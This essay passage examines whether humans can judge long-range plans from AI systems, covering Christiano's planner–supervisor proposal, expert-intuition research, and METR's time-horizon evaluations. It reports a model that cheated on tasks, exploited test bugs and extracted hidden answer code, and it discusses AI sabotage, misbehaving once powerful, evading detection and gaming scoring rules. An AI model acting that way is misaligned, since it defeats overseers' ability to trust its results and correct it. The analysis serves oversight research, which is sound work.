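Here $s$ is a possible future, $P(s \mid \text{plan})$ is its probability if people follow the plan, and $U(s)$ is how good it would be. A producer can describe one future in convincing detail, but that future is only one term of the sum. Suppose a plan gains 10 units if it works and loses 2,000 if it goes badly wrong. If the chance of disaster is 0.4%, the plan is worth about +2. If the chance is 1%, it is worth about −10. The two cases look almost the same to a judge because the plan works at least 99 times out of 100 in both. Even if someone could carry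 out the riskier plan 100 times, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no disaster.

Other people also respond to plans. A company that cuts its prices has to consider whether its rivals will match the cut, advertise more or complain to a regulator. If opponents choose their response after seeing the plan, the judge has to evaluate the plan against the most damaging response, and a response that nobody thought of can reverse the verdict. Yudkowsky relies on this difficulty when he claims that people cannot check a plan from a system smarter than they are. In that case, the opponent may be the system itself.

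Experience corrects such mistakes slowly. Suppose that a good strategist's plans succeed 70% of the time and a poor one's 40% of the time, and that a judge starts out thinking a strategist is equally likely to be either. One success raises the probability that the strategist is good from 50% to only 64%. It typically takes about 16 results to become 95% sure. If each plan takes five years and the strategist runs one at a time, 16 results take 80 years.

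A judge also never sees what the rejected plan would have done. A company that chose one of two markets and made a profit doesn't know whether it would have made twice as much in the other. Kahneman and Klein think many of the bold decisions that business books celebrate owe more to luck than to genius. Sometimes the judge's own actions affect the result. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his hunches kept coming true.

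### A planner and a supervisor that learn together

Optimists can accept all this and answer that AI can help the judge. In 2022 Christiano sketched an arrangement in which one AI system, the *planner*, proposes plans and another, the *supervisor*, helps people judge them. The two can be outputs of the same neural network. People judge a random sample of the planner's decisions by their expected consequences, with the supervisor's help, and their verdict is the planner's reward. The supervisor answers questions about the plans, and people also score its answers, again with its help. For example, someone might ask how turning on a machine will affect the temperature in a room, and the supervisor might answer that there is a 30% chance that it falls and a 70% chance that it stays the same.

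The supervisor and the planner learn from the same data, so the supervisor should know what the planner knows. If the planner uses a calculator or runs an experiment, the supervisor sees the result too. Christiano wanted the supervisor's answers to be at least as accurate as the beliefs the planner implicitly acts on, so that a clever plan to take power away from people would get a low rating. He did not expect the supervisor to predict the future perfectly.

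A sceptic gave Christiano a counterexample in which people and their supervisor learn to judge plans that reach up to a day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and recommends a harmful plan, which they approve because it unfolds too slowly for them to recognise the harm. Christiano asked how the planner had learnt this without acting on such long plans. It might have learnt to reason for more steps, or to rely on better predictions. Whatever the answer, he saw no reason why the supervisor would not gain the same ability. The sceptic suggested that a planner might pick up a technique by trying ten things on the internet and finding that the tenth works. Christiano replied that the supervisor would learn from the same ten attempts.

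This is a good reply to the idea that planning ability must exceed judging ability. A planner also can't deliberately exploit a consequence it doesn't foresee, so a supervisor that reported everything the planner foresaw would expose any deliberate sabotage. It would miss the planner's honest mistakes, because it would share them. For example, if neither foresees that a new product will cause a bank run, the supervisor will sincerely but wrongly say the product is safe.

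The arrangement depends on the supervisor reporting what the network knows. Christiano said that his research focused on cases where the planner implicitly understands something about a plan and the supervisor doesn't use this knowledge in its answers. Training alone may not prevent that. People can check an answer about next week by waiting, but they have to score an answer about the next ten years by how convincing it sounds, which rewards the same kind of persuasion that misled the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues. So a supervisor trained to answer honestly on questions that people can check must also answer honestly on questions that they can't.

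The sceptic still worried that the planner would become part of something larger. It might keep notes on the internet, rely on other programs, or build a successor. Christiano answered that a plan's consequences include its effects on alignment, so people and their supervisor should judge those too. If the planner builds a dangerous successor, either the judges failed to notice the danger or the planner did not follow their judgement. He thought it better to look for the particular failure than to assume there must be one somewhere.

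### Checking a plan in stages

Judges can also approve a plan one stage at a time, looking at the results of each stage before deciding about the next. Suppose a good plan passes each of five milestones 90% of the time and a bad plan 60% of the time. A judge who starts out undecided is 88% sure the plan is good after it passes all five. If the plan fails early, the judge can abandon it before much is lost.

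Staged checking works if early results help predict later ones. A bad plan that goes wrong only at the end passes the first four milestones as often as a good one, so the judge learns nothing from them. An AI system that intended to misbehave once it had enough power would choose such a plan. Even if the system has no bad intentions, the milestones may measure the wrong thing, as the early tests did for the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied. Staged checking also fails if a stage involves something that can't be undone, such as publishing a dangerous method.

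One programmer's account of his everyday work shows that the size of the piece being checked matters too. When a colleague writes the next step of his program, the programmer is lost even after an explanation and would rather have written it himself. When the colleague builds a complete feature, the programmer can review it much faster than he could have built it. He often can't tell whether it was the right feature without knowing the plan for the whole project, though he can see a few months later whether people use it. He would rather decide what kind of product the company should make than judge somebody else's decision. Dividing work into stages helps most when each stage is a finished piece with its own test, and the choice of direction is never such a piece.

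### When experience makes a good judge

A judge who can't assess a plan directly might still trust the planner's record, or rely on an expert with long experience of similar plans. Kahneman and Klein asked when experts deserve such trust, having come to the question from opposite sides. Klein had studied fire crew commanders, expecting them to choose between two options. They usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they saw a problem. More than ten years of experience let them do this well under pressure. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He remained sure that he could tell who would do well even though the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

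The two agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what will happen, and they have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Both conditions hold for nurses in newborn intensive care, some of whom could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although they could not at first explain how. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

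Long-range political forecasts don't meet the conditions for reliable expert intuition. Philip Tetlock, whose results Kahneman and Klein summarise, collected predictions of strategic and economic events from highly educated, experienced experts over many years. Their long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many small accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

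Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by James Shanteau that found skilled judgement among test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, and poor judgement among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists, since people can be good at one part of a job and bad at another. For example, auditors do well with figures such as unpaid invoices but may do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. This suggests that a reviewer who is good at finding honest mistakes may still miss deception.

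Experts often can't tell when they have left their area of skill. Financial analysts may get plenty of feedback on a company's short-term performance, which builds their confidence, but feedback on their long-term judgements is late, sparse and ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein therefore suggest assessing a judgement by how predictable the environment is and how much chance the judge has had to learn it, rather than by the judge's confidence.

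If long-term events are impossible for anyone to predict, an AI strategist can't foresee them either, and its plans would be less dangerous. But Tetlock's study of experts shows only that these forecasts are too hard for people. A system that found weak patterns people miss could make plans that reach further ahead than people can judge, and they would have to learn from its results whether to trust it.

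Those results are also useful only if they aren't misleading. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly (METR, 2026). METR took some comfort from this because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learnt to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore good evidence about a planner, but much weaker evidence if the planner is trying to build one.

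### Simple rules against detailed judgement

Instead of judging a plan in detail, a supervisor can apply a simple rule, such as a formula based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared human judgement with mechanical rules, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The rules did better than people in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight. They also usually cost less.

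Rules outperform human judges largely because they are consistent. In an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg built a formula that imitated how that clinician weighed the test scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same case, which people often fail to do.

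Kahneman and Klein say that a rule of this kind needs a body of similar cases, the right variables, a measurable outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Loan applications meet these requirements, and lenders have largely replaced human judgement with formulas. A plan to enter a familiar market may come close to meeting them, but a plan to align the first AI system that outperforms its developers doesn't, because there are no similar cases to learn from. Optimisation pressure also changes the conditions, because a planner with access to the rule can write plans that score well on it without being good, just as language models have learnt to get high scores from a reward model without giving good answers.

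Simple outside checks probably beat detailed judgement for plans that people have tried many times, but they help least with the unusual plans that people most need to judge. A board that picks the best-looking of ten proposals will on average overrate it, just as a judge overrates the highest-scoring of many outputs. The board can still use an outside check to correct for this, by discounting the winner's apparent advantage, even if it doesn't understand the proposal.

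Kahneman and Klein both recommend the *premortem*, Klein's name for a check that is more than a formula but less than a full review. The team imagines that its plan has been a disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. People can think of more objections when they are told that failure is certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts that an organisation usually suppresses once it has committed to a plan. An AI critic could do the same with very little effort, but the people who read its list may not be able to tell which objections are serious.

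People sometimes skip even easy checks. Kahneman and Klein discuss this question: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Many people answer 10 cents, though a few seconds of addition would show that this makes the total $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half of the students at some of the best American universities got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

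### Scoring long tasks done by AI

Researchers who measure how well AI systems carry out long tasks have already met some of these difficulties. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI system completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, and a program scores them. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version it was then releasing take people eight hours or more.

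In June, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
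|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, though the model's behaviour is the same in every row. Leaving the attempts out gives a wide interval, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work, because several of the long tasks then have no data. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

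These tasks have hidden tests and definite right answers, so they are much easier to judge than a business strategy. Still, people had to find the cheating and decide what it meant. Evaluation was already difficult before this model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show its upper limit. He adds that in real workplaces goals change as people work, and people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well.

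A longer task is not always proportionally harder. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend to plans that take months is assuming that length relates to difficulty in the same way far beyond the measured tasks.

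METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work seems to describe what makes plans hard. Programs score the tasks, which limits the need for value judgements. No other agents respond to what the system does, few tasks involve scarce resources, and few carry severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin quotes the list in *Against the METR graph* to argue that the measure gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten them. This seems too harsh, because the time horizons METR measures do track real progress on checkable software work. But the list does mean that a long horizon is weak evidence that a system can make long plans, or that people can judge them.

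Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, whereas METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) and *Benchmarking Real Work* both attribute the gap to the selection of easily graded tasks. This is plausible, although the two figures come from different tasks and OpenAI's rates are its own estimates.

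The same update offers weak evidence for the optimists' view. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and monitoring is closer to judging than to producing. Monitoring also has familiar warning signs and quick feedback, the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

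METR has begun to test judgement directly. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

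The rejected evaluations show that experts can still reject poor work of this kind, but not that experts would recognise excellent work. The philosophy result matters more for Christiano's proposal. The supervisor he proposes has to help people judge arguments about consequences that nobody can yet observe, and on a comparable task current models are worse judges than the people they would be helping.
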